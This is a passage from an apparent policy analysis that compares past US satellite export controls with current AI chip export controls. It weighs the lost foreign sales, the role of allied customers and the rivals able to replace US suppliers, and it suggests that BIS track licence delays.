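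The losses abroad did little visible harm to the industry as a whole. Its total sales grew by 44% between 2003 and 2006, its research spending rose by about 8% a year, and no company reported laying off staff because of the controls. Domestic customers, including the Pentagon, accounted for the growth. The AI boom may have hidden chip companies' losses in China in the same way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later led a larger survey, the *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment*. McCormack (2012) reported that it drew more industry comments on export controls than anyone had collected before, many of them hostile. In 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules. This change was a poor test of how much the earlier rules had cost, because European companies that had already removed American parts from their designs had little reason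 to put them back. SpaceX then began launching thousands of its own Starlink satellites, which increased the American share of satellites launched but had nothing to do with export licences.

### Why chips are different

The satellite rules applied to customers almost everywhere, and 73% of the surveyed companies' exports went to allies. When a French operator bought a European satellite to avoid American paperwork, the United States lost a sale without keeping anything from an adversary. Chip controls, by contrast, are meant to prevent sales such as that of an H200 to a Chinese developer. Lost sales of the same size are therefore much stronger evidence of waste for satellites than for chips.

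Europe also had established satellite makers that could replace American parts. The foreign direct product rule leaves chip designers fewer ways around American controls. Foreign rivals are less likely to take over the market quickly, though the growth of Chinese equipment makers shows that they can for some products.

Chip companies depend far more on foreign customers than the space industry did, making over 80% of their sales abroad. Exports were only 6% to 10% of the space industry's revenue, so it could lose a large part of them and still grow. However, Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill and could offer many of its chips to other buyers, whereas a satellite designed for one operator is harder to resell.

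The satellite case is most relevant to chip sales in friendly countries. Since November 2026, a Malaysian data center not owned by an American company may have to wait for a licence before receiving Nvidia's chips, even if it has no Chinese tenants. If BIS approves nearly all such applications but takes months, some customers may look for other suppliers, as satellite operators did. BIS could detect this early by tracking and publishing how long applications take, how many it refuses and how many customers withdraw while waiting. These figures would not show anything about Chinese AI, and BIS could compile them without estimating what the controls have achieved.
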